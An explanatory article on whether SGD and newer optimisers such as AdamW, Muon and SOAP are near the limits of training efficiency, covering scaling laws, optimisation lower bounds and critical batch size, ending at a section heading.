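# How close SGD and its successors are to the limits of training efficiency

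## What does it mean for a training algorithm to be near the limit of efficiency?

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the basic procedure for training neural networks. It changes a network's parameters, the numbers that determine how the network turns inputs into outputs, in many small steps, each meant to reduce the error on a small random sample of the training data. Almost every large network of the past decade, including language models, was trained with SGD or a descendant of it. An optimiser is the rule that turns the measured slopes of the error into parameter changes. AdamW is the standard optimiser for language models, but newer ones now compete with it, such as Muon, which transforms the update of each weight matrix as a whole.

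Training runs are expensive, so researchers have long asked how much further the cost could fall. If today's optimisers are close to the best possible, cheaper or better models will have to come from more chips, more data or other network designs. If they are far from it, a new update rule could multiply the value of existing hardware, perhaps suddenly, so the question comes up in forecasts of AI progress. People in that debate sometimes call the unexploited gain "free energy", though "headroom" is a plainer word. To make the claim that SGD is near the limit definite, we have to specify the algorithm, the limit and the resource being measured.

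### Loss, gradient and step

Let θ stand for all the parameters of a network, a list of d numbers, where d may run to billions. For each training example i, a loss function ℓᵢ(θ) gives a number that grows as the network's output gets worse. In a language model the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. Training looks for parameters that make the average over all n examples small:

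L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓᵢ(θ)

The gradient of L is a list of d slopes, one for each parameter, and each slope gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter grows. A short enough move against the gradient therefore lowers the loss. Computing the exact gradient takes a pass through the whole data set, and SGD avoids this by averaging the slopes over a random batch of examples. Schmidt (2022), in *Introduction to Optimization*, puts the saving in one comparison: with a billion examples, a step on a single example costs a billion times less than a step on all of them. The batch gradient gₜ at step t is noisy but right on average, and plain SGD uses it directly:

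θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η gₜ

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. The method's weak point is that every parameter shares the same η. It must be small in steep directions of the loss surface, where a long step would overshoot and land higher up the other side, but large in flat directions to make any progress.

The conference tutorial *Is numerical optimization theory irrelevant to machine learning practice in 2026?* (2026) illustrates the conflict with a bowl-shaped loss whose curvature is 100, 90, 10 and 1 along its four directions. A step of exact gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the remaining distance to the minimum along a direction of curvature h by (1 − ηh). The best fixed learning rate is 2/(100 + 1), about 0.02, which shrinks the distance along the steepest and flattest directions by only 2% a step, so cutting it tenfold takes about 115 steps.

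Newton's method reaches the minimum of a quadratic loss in one step. It multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss, so it takes short steps where the surface curves sharply and long ones where it is flat. For a network with d parameters, the Hessian has d × d entries. A billion parameters would give it 10¹⁸ entries, making it far too large to store, let alone invert. Reaching the minimum in one step also requires an exact gradient and a perfectly quadratic loss. Schmidt warns that with noisy batches, one should probably not trust local estimates of curvature.

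Most optimisers that compete with SGD are designed to gain part of the benefit of Newton's method with a manageable amount of computation and memory. *OmniOpt* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than a hundred of them, describes how they typically multiply the gradient by a preconditioner, a matrix used in place of the inverse Hessian. For plain SGD, the preconditioner is the identity matrix, which leaves the gradient unchanged.

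### Momentum, Adam and AdamW

Momentum keeps the single learning rate but replaces the latest gradient with a running average of recent ones:

mₜ = β₁ mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁) gₜ

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η mₜ

The constant β₁, often 0.9, sets how slowly old slopes fade from the average. Slopes that flip sign from step to step cancel out in the average, while those that persist add up.

Adam keeps that average and adds a second one, of the squared gradients, with its own constant β₂ (often 0.999). The square applies to each parameter's slope separately:

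vₜ = β₂ vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂) gₜ²

Both averages start at zero and are therefore too small at first. Adam corrects for this by dividing them by factors that approach 1 as training goes on:

m̂ₜ = mₜ / (1 − β₁ᵗ), v̂ₜ = vₜ / (1 − β₂ᵗ)

AdamW then makes this update:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η m̂ₜ / (√v̂ₜ + ε) − η λ θₜ

The constant ε prevents division by zero. The last term is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero with strength λ; when λ = 0, the formula is plain Adam. Earlier implementations added weight decay to the loss, so Adam also divided it by √v̂ₜ, which weakened it for parameters with large gradients. AdamW avoids this by applying weight decay outside the division.

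Suppose two parameters both have the value 1, their gradients are 2 and 0.002, and the learning rate is 0.01. Plain SGD moves the first by 0.02 and the second by 0.00002. After one step, Adam's averages for the first parameter are m = 0.2 and v = 0.004. Bias correction changes these to 2 and 4, and dividing 2 by √4 gives 1. For the second parameter, the corrected values are 0.002 and 0.000004, and the ratio is again 1. Because of this division, Adam moves both parameters by 0.01. Weight decay of strength 0.1 would subtract a further 0.001 from each.

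Suppose that on the next step the first parameter's gradient flips to −2 while the second's stays at 0.002. For the first parameter, the average of its gradients nearly cancels, so Adam moves it by only about 0.0005. Adam moves the second by the full 0.01 again. Adam therefore takes long steps where the slope is consistent, even if the slope is small.

Whether that is an improvement depends on the loss surface. If the second parameter has a small slope because it is on a gentle incline far from its best value, equal steps help, since SGD would move it very slowly. If its slope is small because it is already within 0.002 of its best value, Adam's step carries it 0.008 past the target. No update rule can be best on every surface, so any claim about the limit of efficiency depends on the kind of loss surface that real networks have.

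### The limit depends on what one counts

The efficiency frontier is the lowest loss that any training algorithm could reach with a given amount of a resource, and headroom is the distance between current methods and that frontier. At least five resources are used to measure efficiency: steps, tokens of training data, arithmetic operations (FLOP), wall-clock time, and memory.

Steps, tokens, FLOP, hours and memory do not all improve together. Larger batches reduce the number of steps, but beyond the critical batch size they mostly use more tokens. FLOP measure only arithmetic. Under the convention in *Estimation*, the method notes of Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of notable AI models, a multiplication with its addition counts as two FLOP whatever the number format. A run that switches to a shorter and faster format can therefore take fewer hours while using the same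 number of FLOP. Adam also needs memory for two running averages that plain SGD does not store. Li and colleagues put these at 8 bytes per parameter, or about 56 gigabytes for a model of 7 billion parameters.

A training method can use less of one resource but more of another. In a hypothetical case, two methods train a network of 1 billion parameters to the same loss. Method B needs 30% fewer tokens than method A, but its extra matrix operations add 5% to the arithmetic per token. They also add 50% to the time per token, because much of that work runs slowly on the chips. The speed-up for each resource is the factor by which B reduces the amount needed.

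| Resource | Method A | Method B | Speed-up of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps (1 million tokens each) | 100,000 | 70,000 | 1.43 |
| Tokens | 100 billion | 70 billion | 1.43 |
| FLOP | 6.0 × 10²⁰ | 4.4 × 10²⁰ | 1.36 |
| Hours | 100 | 105 | 0.95 |
| Optimiser memory | 8 GB | 16 GB | 0.5 |

A laboratory short of data would choose B, and one that pays for chips by the hour would stay with A. Real optimisers can also lose much of their advantage when it is measured in time instead of tokens. In *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters with five optimisers. One of them, SOAP, runs Adam in coordinates fitted to the curvature of each weight matrix. On one model family, each token used with SOAP was worth 2.57 tokens used with AdamW, but SOAP's advantage in wall-clock time was only a factor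 of 1.44. Muon's advantage fell from 2.08 to 1.01.

Those pairs are not strictly comparable. The fit also includes a factor for how much an optimiser effectively enlarges or shrinks the model. Muon's value for this factor rose from 0.96 to 1.22 when Volkova and colleagues switched from tokens to hours, so some of its advantage moved there instead of disappearing. The timings also depend on the code and hardware. Better engineering can recover lost hours, but a saving in tokens depends little on the quality of the software.

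When efficiency involves several resources, the frontier is a surface rather than a single point. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, a post from the forecasting debate, borrows a term from economics and calls a design on that surface Pareto-optimal, meaning that no important variable can improve unless another gets worse. The post argues that young engineering fields start well inside the surface and can at first improve one variable with little or no harm to the rest. Today's optimisers seem to offer mostly trade-offs. In the benchmark of Li and colleagues, which covers image classification and language models of 60 million to 1 billion parameters, no optimiser was best on convergence, cost, memory, stability, robustness and generalisation all at once. That result is consistent with a field near its Pareto surface, but equally consistent with one in which everyone has explored the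 same small region of possible designs.

### Three limits, and three meanings of "SGD"

The frontier also depends on which algorithms we allow. The narrowest class contains algorithms that receive gradients of the same network on batches of the same data and differ only in their update rule. SGD, Adam and Muon all belong to this class. We call the best possible result within it the same-gradients limit.

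A wider class of training algorithms includes any procedure that produces parameters for a fixed network from fixed data. These procedures may compute second derivatives, reorder the examples, go over the hard ones several times or search for parameters without gradients. Newton's method belongs to this class because it needs the Hessian. The same-architecture limit is the best result that any procedure in the class can achieve.

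The any-learner limit is the broadest of the three. It is the most competence that any learner could get from a given amount of data or computation, with nothing held fixed, not even the learner's design. Humans learn a language from far less text than a language model reads, and that comparison is relevant to this limit but not to the other two.

Each broader comparison includes every method allowed in the narrower one, so its efficiency limit is at least as high. But evidence about one limit doesn't always apply to the others. A theorem that no update rule can extract more from the same gradients would not constrain the other two limits. The human example is not evidence about whether a better rule than AdamW exists for a given network.

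The term "SGD" is used just as loosely. Strictly, it means the plain update rule with one learning rate for all parameters. The 2026 tutorial calls SGD the most popular algorithm in deep learning but includes its descendants, Adam and AdamW, in that description, and in forecasting debates the word often covers any learning by gradients. So "SGD is near the frontier" can be a claim about plain SGD, about the best optimiser now known, or about gradient-based learning as a whole. The first two claims usually concern the same-gradients or the same-architecture limit. The third makes sense only against the any-learner limit, and it is by far the strongest, because it implies that no way of learning, discovered or not, would do much better.

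### Which part of the loss can an optimiser change?

For language models there is a formula that helps to locate the headroom. A scaling law describes how the final loss falls as models and data grow. The most popular one, which Volkova and colleagues credit to Hoffmann and colleagues' work of 2022 on the "Chinchilla" model, is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E, A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. E is the loss that would remain with an infinite model and infinite data, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the penalty for a finite model, and B/D^β the penalty for finite training. The exponents α and β set how fast the penalties shrink.

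An optimiser cannot make text more predictable, so it cannot reduce E. It also cannot do much about A/N^α, to the extent that this term reflects what a network of a given size can represent. That leaves B/D^β as the main term an optimiser can reduce. Volkova and colleagues found this division in their data when they gave each optimiser two adjustable factors, one multiplying N and the other D. With AdamW set to 1, the factor on N stayed between 0.95 and 1.02 for every optimiser in both model families, while the factor on D ranged from 1.16 to 2.57.

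For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 30 billion tokens, their fit for AdamW predicts a loss of 2.416, the sum of an irreducible loss E of 2.11, a model penalty of 0.193 and a data penalty of 0.113. The separate constants are very uncertain (A is 4,966 ± 4,612), but their errors largely offset one another in the sum. An optimiser that made every token count double would lower the loss by about 1%, to 2.390, so a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in training compute. At this model size, even a perfect optimiser, which would remove the data penalty altogether, could lower the loss by only about 5%, to 2.303.

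It would not reach that floor either. In a run that reads each text once, D measures both how long the optimiser worked and how much information it received, so B/D^β combines the loss from limited optimisation with the loss from limited information. A better update rule can waste less of the information in the text, but it cannot supply facts that the text did not contain. How much optimisers can still improve depends on how the term divides between these two losses, which cannot be determined from the fitted formula.

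The gain from a better optimiser also depends on whether it changes only the coefficient B or the exponent β as well. A lower B saves the same fraction of tokens at every scale, while a higher β saves a larger fraction as training grows. Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, found a large change of exponent in random-feature regression, a simplified model in which only the last layer learns. For data with a spectrum like that of natural language, loss fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of about 0.12 under gradient descent and 0.31 under the full natural gradient, an idealised preconditioned method. Halving the loss takes a model about 320 times larger at the first exponent and about 9 times larger at the second. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues instead that a wide range of architectures shares one set of exponents, and that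 the choice of optimiser, like batch size and schedule, shifts only the coefficients.

Experiments on language models have not settled whether optimisers share the same scaling exponents. When Volkova and colleagues fitted a separate law to each optimiser, β was 0.38 for AdamW and between 0.24 and 0.27 for the four newer methods, which would suggest that the newer methods scale worse. But dropping a single run changed the constants considerably, so they gave all optimisers the same exponents. The shared law fitted the runs less closely but predicted the 1.5-billion-parameter models with less than half the error. That is a good reason to use it for planning, but weaker evidence that the exponents are equal, because the method assumes they are. In the idealised quadratic problem they analyse, accelerated gradient descent does have a better exponent than ordinary gradient descent.

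### A common currency

Reductions in tokens, hours and loss are hard to compare with each other, and harder still to compare with gains from better data or new architectures. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) converts improvements into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the old method's training compute would have to grow to match the new one. This measure works for almost any improvement. For example, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applies it to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, by estimating how much more pre-training compute the older GPT-4o would have needed to reach o1's scores.

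If a new optimiser leaves the scaling-law exponents unchanged, a reduction in tokens converts easily into a reduction in compute, because training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, N, times the number of tokens, D. If the new optimiser reaches the same loss with D tokens as the old one does with 2D, the old one needs twice the compute to match it. This remains true when each method uses its own best balance of model size and data. If the new optimiser also needs 5% more arithmetic per token, the gain is 2/1.05, or about 1.9. If the exponents differ, the gain varies with scale, so a gain measured on small models is weak evidence of the gain on large ones.

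Compute-equivalent gain counts only computation, not training time. Method B in the table above has a compute-equivalent gain of 1.36 but would still finish later than the method it is compared with.

### "Free energy"

This debate borrowed the term "free energy" from discussions of markets. In an efficient market, traders have already taken any easy profit, as hungry organisms consume whatever energy they can reach. In training, free energy is a gain that present methods leave unexploited. Laboratories spend heavily on training, so they should soon adopt any easy, obvious improvement. But large gains may remain if they are hard to find or put into practice, so the absence of easy gains does not show that current methods are at the limit of efficiency.

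The term "free energy" also has an older meaning in statistical physics, F = U − TS, which appears in work on SGD. *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025) proposes that SGD with a fixed learning rate settles into a distribution of parameter values that minimises F. Here U is the expected training loss, S is the entropy of that distribution, and T is an effective temperature that rises with the learning rate. The hypothesis describes where SGD settles, not how many tokens or hours another algorithm would need to reach the same loss, so SGD could minimise F and still be far from the limit of efficiency.

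## What do theorems prove about the best possible optimiser?

Optimisation theory can prove that no algorithm will beat a certain speed, provided one fixes in advance what the algorithm may know about the loss. Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin set out the standard way of doing this in 1983. They treated the loss as a black box. An algorithm may submit any point θ to an "oracle", which returns the loss and the gradient there, and it has no other access to the function. A lower bound is then a theorem about queries: every algorithm that makes fewer than N of them ends with an error above ε on at least one function of a stated class. (Here ε is a target accuracy, unrelated to the small constant in Adam.)

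Sébastien Bubeck's textbook *Convex Optimization* (2014) notes that the model puts no limit on computation between queries, so the bounds cover even update rules that need impractical amounts of it. For the same reason, the bounds give no figure for FLOP or hours. They are a version of the same-gradients limit, but for the hardest function in a class rather than for a particular network. A method that reaches such a bound is "minimax optimal", meaning that it needs the fewest possible queries in the worst case. *Optimization in Theory and Practice* (2025) explains that this label is relative to a class of algorithms and a class of problems, so a method can lose it when either class changes.

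### Acceleration and the condition number

The theory is most complete for convex losses, which are bowl-shaped. A straight line between two points on the surface never passes below it, so every local minimum is also a global minimum. The condition number of such a loss, κ = h_max/h_min, is the ratio of its largest curvature to its smallest. It is 1 for a perfectly round bowl and large for a long, narrow valley.

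Gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to κ. The lower bound of Nemirovski and Yudin grows only with √κ, and in 1983 Yurii Nesterov found a simple method that reaches it. In the version for known κ, each step is

θₖ₊₁ = yₖ − (1/h_max) ∇L(yₖ)

yₖ₊₁ = θₖ₊₁ + β (θₖ₊₁ − θₖ), with β = (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1)

This is a form of momentum. The method first moves further in the direction of its last update, to the point y, and computes the gradient there instead of at θ.

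The proof that no gradient method can improve on the rate of Nesterov's method uses a single function, which *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of Nesterov's work, describes in full. The function's parameters form a chain in which each interacts only with its two neighbours. At the starting point, where all parameters are zero, only the first has a slope. Once the first has moved, the second acquires a slope, then the third. After k queries, a method that moves only along the gradients it has received can have changed at most k parameters. The chain has 2k + 1, and all of them must move to reach the minimum. The parameters still at zero leave an error of at least 3h_max R²/(32(k + 1)²), where R is the distance from the start to the minimum. Nesterov's method guarantees an error of at most 2h_max R²/(k + 1)², which shrinks at the same rate.

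An algorithm cannot avoid the limit set by the chain by moving in other directions, or at random. *On the Randomized Complexity of Minimizing a Convex Quadratic Function* (2018) proves this with a random family of quadratic losses on which every algorithm, including randomised ones, needs on the order of √κ gradients.

### A valley with κ = 10,000

One example is a quadratic loss in many dimensions, with curvatures ranging from 1 to 10,000, where the question is how many steps it takes to cut the distance to the minimum a thousandfold in every direction. Gradient descent at its best fixed learning rate shrinks the distance along the steepest and flattest directions by only 0.02% a step. Nesterov's method leaves (1 + 0.01k) × 0.99ᵏ of the original distance along the flattest direction after k steps.

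| Method | Information used | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Gradients | 34,539 |
| Nesterov's method | Gradients | 919 |
| Best possible combination of past gradients | Gradients | 381 |
| Newton's method | Gradient and Hessian | 1 |

The figure of 381 is the exact minimum for methods that move only along gradients they have already received, when the curvatures may lie anywhere in the range. It follows from the classical theory of Chebyshev polynomials.

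The lower bound does not apply to Newton's method, because the method uses a Hessian that the oracle does not supply. On a quadratic loss, an algorithm could reconstruct the Hessian by taking one extra gradient for each of the d parameters. *The gradient complexity of linear regression* (2019) proves that when the conditioning is bad enough, any algorithm needs about d gradients, up to logarithmic factors, which is about a billion for a network with a billion parameters.

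Each of these methods is also the optimal solution to some problem. Vastola, Gershman and Rajan (2025), in *Gradient Descent as Loss Landscape Navigation*, penalise a learner for high loss and for abrupt parameter changes, and derive the path with the lowest total penalty. The result is gradient descent if the learner looks only a short way ahead, momentum if it plans further, and Newton's method if it may take one large step on a quadratic surface. Lee and Lee (2025), in *Optimizing Optimizers for Fast Gradient-Based Learning*, look for the update rule that gives the fastest immediate drop in loss. The best rule depends on the statistics of the gradients and on which set of preconditioners the engineer allows. In their tests, one family did best on simple elliptical bowls, while others did better on non-convex surfaces.

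### What noise does to the best preconditioner

The valley example above used exact gradients, but SGD estimates them from random batches. To include the resulting noise, we can keep the curvatures between 1 and 10,000 and use 100 directions. In a direction of curvature h, at distance x from the minimum, the true slope is hx. We assume that the gradient from a single example equals this slope plus random noise of variance h, which is the form noise takes near the solution of a linear regression.

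Newton's method divides this gradient by h, which turns hx into x, so the step removes the whole distance. But it also divides the noise by h, which leaves a random error of variance h/h² = 1/h. This error adds an average loss of ½ × h × 1/h = ½ in every direction, steep or flat. Over 100 directions, one Newton step on one example therefore leaves the loss an average of 50 above its minimum. Averaging the gradient over T examples before the step reduces this excess to 50/T, so reaching an excess loss of 0.001 takes 50,000 examples.

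No preconditioner changes that number, because it multiplies signal and noise by the same factor. No other way of using the gradients reduces it in the worst case either. Each example gives one measurement of the minimum's position with an error variance of 1/h, so T examples determine the position only to within a variance of 1/(hT). A good preconditioner avoids the thousands of steps that gradient descent spends moving slowly along the valley floor, but it still needs the 50,000 examples.

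*Information-theoretic lower bounds on the oracle complexity of stochastic convex optimization* (Agarwal, Bartlett and colleagues, 2010) proves a general version of this for convex losses. The proof uses functions whose minimum depends on the biases of d hidden coins, each of which favours heads or tails by a small margin δ. A query reveals at most one toss of each coin. Minimising the function well requires knowing which way most coins lean, which takes on the order of 1/δ² tosses of each, or about 10,000 for a margin of one percentage point. The error after T queries therefore shrinks no faster than 1/√T, or 1/T if the curvature has a positive minimum.

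Agarwal and colleagues show that these bounds still hold if the oracle also returns all the higher derivatives with every query, or even a complete noisy copy of the function. Curvature information therefore cannot improve the worst-case rate when the oracle is noisy.

### Losses with many valleys

Network losses are not convex, and finding the lowest point of an arbitrary non-convex function is intractable. Theorists therefore settle for a point where the surface is almost level, with a gradient no longer than ε. *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* (Arjevani, Foster and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the gradient changes at a rate of at most h_max, that the starting loss is at most Δ above its lowest value, and that the gradient noise averages to zero with a variance of at most σ². It proves that every algorithm then needs at least a constant times Δ h_max σ²/ε⁴ gradients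 in the worst case. SGD matches this bound up to a constant factor. Halving ε multiplies the number of gradients needed in the worst case by sixteen.

The fourth power comes from another chain. Without noise, the chain needs about Δ h_max/ε² links, and each takes one query. Arjevani and colleagues then put all the noise on the next link, so that a query reveals it with a probability of only about ε²/σ². Each link now takes about σ²/ε² queries, which brings the total to about Δ h_max σ²/ε⁴. In convex problems, the corresponding query counts are added rather than multiplied.

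Fewer gradients suffice if the gradient of a single random example, and not just the average gradient, changes little on average between nearby points. An algorithm can then evaluate the same batch at its old and new positions and track the change in the gradient, which is less noisy than the gradient itself. Methods built on this idea, called variance reduction, need only on the order of 1/ε³ gradients, and Arjevani and colleagues prove that this is also optimal. At ε = 0.01, with all other constants set to 1, the count drops from 100 million to 1 million. If instead the Hessian varies smoothly, a variant of SGD with random perturbations and restarts needs on the order of 1/ε³·⁵ gradients.

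Many networks contain units with a kink in their response, so their losses are not smooth in this sense. *Optimal Stochastic Non-smooth Non-convex Optimization through Online-to-Non-convex Conversion* (2023) extends the lower bound to such functions. It replaces the gradient at a point with an average of gradients over a neighbourhood of radius δ, which gives a bound of order 1/(δε³).

How close plain SGD is to the best possible optimiser therefore depends on the class of problem. The table leaves out constants, and ε is the remaining error for convex losses and the length of the gradient for non-convex ones. With exact gradients, plain SGD is gradient descent.

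| Class of losses | Gradients | Best possible | Does plain SGD reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex, curvature between h_min and h_max | Exact | √κ queries | No, it needs κ |
| Convex, curvature at most h_max | Exact | 1/√ε queries | No, it needs 1/ε |
| Convex, gradients of bounded length | Noisy | Error of 1/√T | Yes |
| The same, with curvature at least h_min | Noisy | Error of 1/T | Up to a logarithm; close relatives reach it |
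| Convex, only k of d parameters non-zero at the minimum | Noisy | Error of k√(log(d/k)/T) | Not by its usual guarantee |
| Non-convex, curvature at most h_max | Exact | 1/ε² queries | Yes |
| Non-convex, curvature at most h_max | Noisy | 1/ε⁴ queries | Yes |
| The same, with each example's gradient smooth on average | Noisy | 1/ε³ queries | No, variance reduction does |

When only a few parameters are non-zero, the optimal method is mirror descent, a relative of SGD that measures the length of a step differently. If 100 of a million parameters are non-zero, the usual guarantee for SGD requires several hundred times as many examples as the guarantee for mirror descent.

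### An experiment with teacher networks

None of these functions is a neural network. Zhu, Jeon and Van Roy (2022), in *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Near Optimal?*, asked the question about actual networks, though very small ones. They drew a random "teacher" network with d inputs and one hidden layer of M units, fed it random inputs, and added noise to its outputs. A second network then had to learn the teacher's function from N of these examples. They varied d and M from 1 to 128, ran at least 32 trials of each configuration, and kept doubling N until the average error fell below a target ε. (Their ε is the squared error relative to the noise.)

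They compared the trained networks with a result from *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Supervised Learning* (2022), by Jeon and Van Roy. It states that an ideal Bayesian learner, which knows the distribution the teacher came from, needs at most on the order of dM/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors. The trained networks came close to the same scaling, with N about 1.79 dM/ε at the lower noise level and about 1.11 dM/ε at the higher one. By this formula, learning a teacher with 64 inputs and 64 hidden units (about 4,200 parameters) to ε = 0.1 at the lower noise level would take about 73,000 examples.

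That is evidence that gradient training can use data efficiently, but it is little evidence of how much optimisers could still improve. The comparison is with an upper bound on the number of examples the ideal learner needs. Zhu and colleagues knew of no tight lower bound for random teachers, so the ideal learner might need fewer. The match is in how the number of examples grows with d and M, not in the constant factor. It also weakens at high accuracy, where the number of examples grew noticeably faster than 1/ε.

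Despite the paper's title, the optimiser was Adam, with batches of 64. A search over network widths also contributed to the result. At the lower noise level, networks with exactly the teacher's width had a median error about 1.5 times that of networks with a tuned width. The procedure was efficient in examples but not in computation. Including the width search, it used each example roughly 1,600 to 1,900 times. A better update rule could cut those repetitions tenfold without changing the number of examples, and the experiment would not have detected the difference. Language models differ in that they mostly read each text once.

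### From "minimax optimal" to "no headroom"

SGD is minimax optimal for smooth non-convex losses with noisy gradients, but this does not mean that little is left to gain on neural networks, even if their losses fit that description. Adam receives the same gradients as SGD and can still do much better. The tutorial *Is numerical optimization theory irrelevant to machine learning practice in 2026?* recalls that around 2015 theory and practice seemed to be converging on SGD methods with good guarantees, until Adam "worked dramatically better" on neural networks.

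Theorems that assume a finite h_max do not strictly apply to neural networks, because the curvature of a network's loss is unbounded over the whole parameter space. Even where a bound exists, it can be much larger than the curvature at the current parameters. In the tutorial's example of logistic regression, a simple classifier, the curvature is about 25 times smaller than the global bound once the model gives every correct label a probability above 0.99, so gradient descent can take steps 25 times longer. Some theorists now let the permitted curvature grow with the gradient. *Descending Everest, Part I* (2026) proves lower bounds under that looser assumption, but for convex functions.

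The teacher networks show that the worst case can be much harder than the typical one. Zhu and colleagues cite two proofs from 2020 that, for gradient descent to learn every teacher with one hidden layer, the number of examples or steps must grow faster than any polynomial in the network's size. For randomly drawn teachers, they found almost linear growth. But average-case bounds are not always lower. *Lower Bounds on the Oracle Complexity of Nonsmooth Convex Optimization* (2014) finds average-case bounds that match the worst-case ones, though it averages over functions chosen for their difficulty. The relevance of these bounds to training depends on whether the losses of real networks resemble those functions, and no theorem settles that.

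The theorems are also loose about constant factors. In the valley with κ = 10,000, Nesterov's method counts as optimal under the theorems but takes 2.4 times the minimum possible number of steps. That factor is close to the largest saving in tokens over AdamW that Volkova and colleagues measured for any optimiser. For smooth convex losses, Gasnikov and colleagues report that later work found the exactly optimal method, which halves Nesterov's error bound. Since the error falls with the square of the number of steps, this reduces the steps needed by a factor of about 1.4. No comparable constant exists for training a network.

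The most serious gap is the assumption that the optimiser treats the problem as a black box. Gasnikov and colleagues describe how interior-point methods, which use the problem's explicit formula, generally outperformed the "unimprovable" gradient methods wherever they applied. The lower bounds remained true but no longer covered the best algorithm. The designer of an optimiser also knows a network's formula, including which parameters form a matrix, how the layers connect and how the outputs enter the loss. Matrix-based optimisers use a little of that knowledge, and the Gauss-Newton method, which builds its curvature estimate from the network's outputs, uses more.

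The bounds still rule out an optimiser that improves on SGD's rate for all smooth losses, so a large gain has to come from some further regularity that networks or their data have. Better curvature estimates also cannot remove the error that comes from having seen too few examples. The tutorial quotes James Martens, who considers the distinction between "gradient-dominated" and "noise-dominated" training the most important thing optimisation theory has to offer. A preconditioner can save most of the steps while the gradient dominates, as it did in the valley, but very few once noise dominates. The batch size largely determines when that change happens.

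## How far behind Adam is plain SGD, and why does batch size matter?

Doubling the batch size halves the variance of the gradient noise but doubles the arithmetic per step. How much the larger batch helps depends on the optimiser. On language models, plain SGD falls far behind Adam when batches are large but nearly matches it when they are very small.

### The critical batch size

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, calculated what a larger batch gains. Let g be the true gradient, H the Hessian, and Σ the covariance matrix of the gradients of single examples. On a locally quadratic loss, one step of SGD with learning rate η changes the expected loss by

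−η|g|² + ½η² (gᵀHg + tr(HΣ)/B)

The first term is the gain from moving downhill. Inside the brackets, gᵀHg is the cost of curvature along the gradient, and tr(HΣ)/B is the cost of noise, to which steep directions contribute most. (The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.) With the best choice of η, the expected drop in loss is

ΔL = ΔL_max/(1 + B_noise/B), with B_noise = tr(HΣ)/(gᵀHg)

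Here ΔL_max is the drop in loss that a noiseless gradient would give, and B_noise is the gradient noise scale. If B_noise is 1,000 examples, a step with a batch of 100 achieves 9% of ΔL_max, a batch of 1,000 achieves 50%, and a batch of 10,000 achieves 91%.

Suppose that the noise scale stays constant during a run. The number of steps S needed to reach a given loss is then S_min(1 + B_noise/B), where S_min is the number needed with enormous batches. The number of examples is E = BS, which works out as E_min(1 + B/B_noise), where E_min = S_min × B_noise is the number needed with tiny batches. Multiplying the two relative excesses gives

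(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1

McCandlish and colleagues reach the same relation for whole runs by averaging over many steps. They define the critical batch size as B_crit = E_min/S_min, where E_min is the minimum number of examples and S_min is the minimum number of steps. A run at that batch size takes twice both minimums.

For example, suppose a model needs at least 10,000 steps to reach a certain loss, however large the batch, and at least 10 billion tokens, however small the batch. Its critical batch size is 1 million tokens.

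| Batch size in tokens | Steps | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 110,000 | 11 billion |
| 1 million | 20,000 | 20 billion |
| 10 million | 11,000 | 110 billion |

Raising the batch size from the smallest to the critical size multiplies the tokens needed by 1.8 and cuts the steps by 82%. Another tenfold increase multiplies the tokens by 5.5 and cuts the remaining steps by only 45%.

Across eight tasks, from recognising digits to playing the video game Dota 2, the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten. It is a poorer guide for language models. The derivation assumes SGD, and McCandlish and colleagues mostly computed a simpler ratio, tr(Σ)/|g|², which equals the noise scale only if the loss has the same curvature in every direction.

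In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size directly on two open language models, OLMo 1B and 7B. From each of several checkpoints, they started short runs of 2 billion tokens with different batch sizes, raising the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. They took the critical size to be the largest batch whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the loss with smaller batches. For both models, it was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and levelled off at about 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens, or 17 million tokens. The simpler ratio underestimated it by several orders of magnitude.

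The 17 million figure is probably too high. Late in a run of hundreds of billions of tokens, another 2 billion tokens lower the loss by far less than 0.01, so a branch could waste most of its data and still pass the test. A second experiment is more convincing because it compares final losses. Merrill and colleagues trained the 1B model with a batch size that doubled as the critical batch size grew. It took 43% fewer steps than the original run and reached a slightly lower loss.

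The critical batch size grows with the amount of training data and hardly depends on the size of the model. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) fitted it as 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens, where D is the number of training tokens. This gives about 390,000 tokens for a run of 1 billion tokens and 3.4 million for a run of 100 billion. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) used this formula to choose its batch sizes. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also finds that the relation between batch size and steps shifts with data but hardly with model size. Its fitted law allows a best batch size above one, whereas under the 2018 formula a smaller batch always saves data.

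Batch size can exceed the fitted value without raising the loss much. For a run of 10.4 billion tokens, the 2024 fit gives a batch size of about 1.2 million tokens. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), the best loss for such a run varied by no more than 0.001 across batch sizes from 256,000 to 1 million tokens, and stayed within 0.004 at 2 million.

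### Why preconditioning pays off with large batches

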